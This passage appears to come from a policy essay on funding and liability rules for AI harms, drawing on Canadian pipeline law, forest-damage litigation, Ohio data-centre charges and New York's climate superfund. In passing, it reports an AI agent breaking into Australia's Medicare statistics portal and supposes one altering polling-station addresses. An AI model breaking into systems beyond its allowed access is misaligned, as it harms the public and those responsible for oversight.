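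If the responsible pipeline company cannot repay public money, other pipeline companies must pay a charge, which is a starting point for such a levy. But that charge applies only after a release has been traced to a particular pipe. A fund for raised risk would have to collect money without an identified release or source.

A flat levy gives developers no reason to make their chatbots safer, because a developer that halves the extra injuries still pays C$1 a user. The regulator could instead base each charge on the system's measured injury rate, so that halving the extra injuries would save the developer C$10 million. If the regulator cannot measure these rates reliably, it would do better to require particular precautions and use the levy only for compensation.

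Owen recommends giving a Digital Safety Commission the power to audit AI systems, obtain data from companies and penalise them. He would also require chatbots to follow a protocol when a user is in crisis. The commission could enforce this requirement without proving that the lack of a protocol had injured anyone.

### Who could sue over damaged public information?

The pipeline rule provides for losses that belong to nobody in particular by allowing a government, and only a government, to sue for lost non-use value. The government sues on behalf of everyone, including people who will never visit the polluted river.

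Reliable public information has a similar value. Even people who never read the news benefit from living in a country where most voters can find out what is true. Suppose the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had also altered the figures, and nobody could restore them with confidence. Few Australians would have used those figures, but many would have lost the benefit of reliable public information, and the government could have claimed compensation on their behalf under a rule modelled on the Canadian one.

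The government would still have to put a price on the loss. Courts can be demanding about this, as the Supreme Court of Canada was in *British Columbia v. Canadian Forest Products Ltd* (2004). In 1992 a fire for which a logging company was largely responsible damaged 1,491 hectares of forest, including trees in areas the province had protected for environmental reasons. An appeal court awarded damages for those trees equal to a third of their commercial price, but the Supreme Court overturned that award. It accepted that governments may sue on the public's behalf in a suitable case, but said that a claim for environmental loss needs a coherent theory of damages, a suitable method of measuring them and supporting evidence. The province kept only the C$3.6 million that the parties had agreed for firefighting and restoration.

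Economists can use surveys to estimate the value of natural resources. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 in the Gulf of Mexico, interviewers asked 3,656 American adults whether they would vote for a programme to prevent another such spill if it meant a one-off tax of US$15 to US$435. The answers implied that an average household would pay at least US$153, or US$17.2 billion nationally. That figure includes both non-use value and the value people place on using the Gulf.

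The same survey shows how imprecise the method can be. When interviewers described a smaller set of injuries that left out harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and young turtles, among other things, the average fell only to US$136. People asked about harm from an AI system would have even less information. An interviewer can say how many birds an oil spill killed, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how much less reliable the news has become.

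Letting a government sue over harm to public information is also worrying, because governments have strong reasons to prefer some news to other news. They have no particular reason to prefer one account of an oiled marsh to another. A minister who could sue an AI company for making public information less reliable might first target information that was embarrassing to the minister. A legislature could reduce this danger by giving the right to sue to an independent body and limiting it to specific resources, such as official statistics, voters' lists and land registries.

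Even a successful claim might bring in little money. If an AI statute followed the pipeline rule by paying such claims last and letting the regulator ignore them when setting required funds, a small developer would have almost no reason to worry about shared goods.

The pipeline rule on response costs may be a more useful model. If an AI agent broke into an election agency's website and changed the addresses of polling stations, the agency might spend C$3 million telling voters the correct ones. The agency would have invoices for that cost, so a court would not need to put a dollar value on the election itself.

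For false news that involves no break-in, regulation looks more promising than any of these claims. Owen recommends visible labels and digital watermarks on AI-generated content, access to data for researchers, and public support for journalism. Labels and watermarks won't stop people who want to deceive, because they can remove them or use a model that doesn't add them. But support for journalism could help readers even if nobody identified the source of a false story.

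### Six data centres and one power station

When many systems cause harm together, the "but for" test can excuse all of their owners. Suppose six data centres each use 20 megawatts, and the local grid can supply 90 megawatts before it needs a new power station. Together they use 120, so the utility builds one and raises everybody's bills. If any one data centre had not existed, the other five would still have used 100 megawatts and the utility would still have built the power station, so each owner can truthfully say that its data centre made no difference.

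AI agents that work together can create the same difficulty. Krook compares this to the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that nobody is clearly responsible for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is hard to trace harm to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Better logs might show which agent in a group took the harmful step, but they would not help Ohio's households, because everyone already knows how much electricity each data centre uses.

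Charging the data centres in advance is much easier. Ohio requires large ones to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. That should keep households from paying for capacity a utility builds to meet demand that never arrives, though critics see flaws in the protection. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

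How companies respond to a tax depends on what is taxed. A tax on electricity encourages a company to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steady, predictable demand. Either works reasonably well because a utility can measure both, and because a megawatt puts the same strain on the grid whoever uses it. Bad advice has no such measure. A tax on the number of words a chatbot produces would be the same for a careful answer and a dangerous one of the same length.

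Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that it is hard to separate AI from other uses of a data centre. They also think taxes may be poorly suited to some harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy. People who suffer discrimination need a right to complain, and it would be odd to let a company discriminate as much as it liked at a fixed price.

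Much of the illustrator's loss comes from competition, which the law does not compensate. If a developer copied her pictures without permission, she may have a copyright claim under existing law, although an American court has held that training a model on books was fair use. Society may still want to help people whose work AI replaces, and Faivre and Cen discuss taxes that could pay for this help. Such taxes would not require a finding that the developer did something wrong.

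### Climate superfund laws

New York tried to charge companies for climate change, a harm with far more causes than Ohio's electricity bills. Its Climate Change Superfund Act of December 2024 would have collected US$75 billion over 25 years from fossil fuel producers and refiners linked to greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law*). Because the charge depended on emissions, the state did not have to prove that a particular company's oil had caused a particular flood.

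Two federal judges have ruled against New York's climate superfund law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. The first held that federal law overrides it because the Clean Air Act does not authorise New York to set up its own compensation scheme for emissions (Law360, *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Law Blocked*). Drugmand thought the legal battle might continue (*Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*, 2026). The ruling came while the US Supreme Court was preparing to hear another major climate case (Dalban, *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Law*, 2026).

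These decisions depend on federal law about emissions and on foreign affairs, so they do not settle whether a state could charge AI developers in the same way. But a state that charged developers for what they do outside the state could expect similar objections, and Congress could pass a law overriding the charge.

The comparison with climate science is less encouraging than the legal one. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company's fuel produced it, so a company's share of emissions is a fair measure of its share of the harm. The same method would work for AI's electricity use but not for injuries from chatbots or for false news, because one badly designed system can do more harm than several popular ones.

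In Canada, a federal charge on AI might be easier to defend than a federal liability rule, because the constitution lets Parliament raise money by any system of taxation. But the money would belong to the government, and the people harmed would have no right to it. If Ohio taxed its data centres, for example, a household would get its US$27 back only if the legislature chose to spend the revenue on electricity bills.
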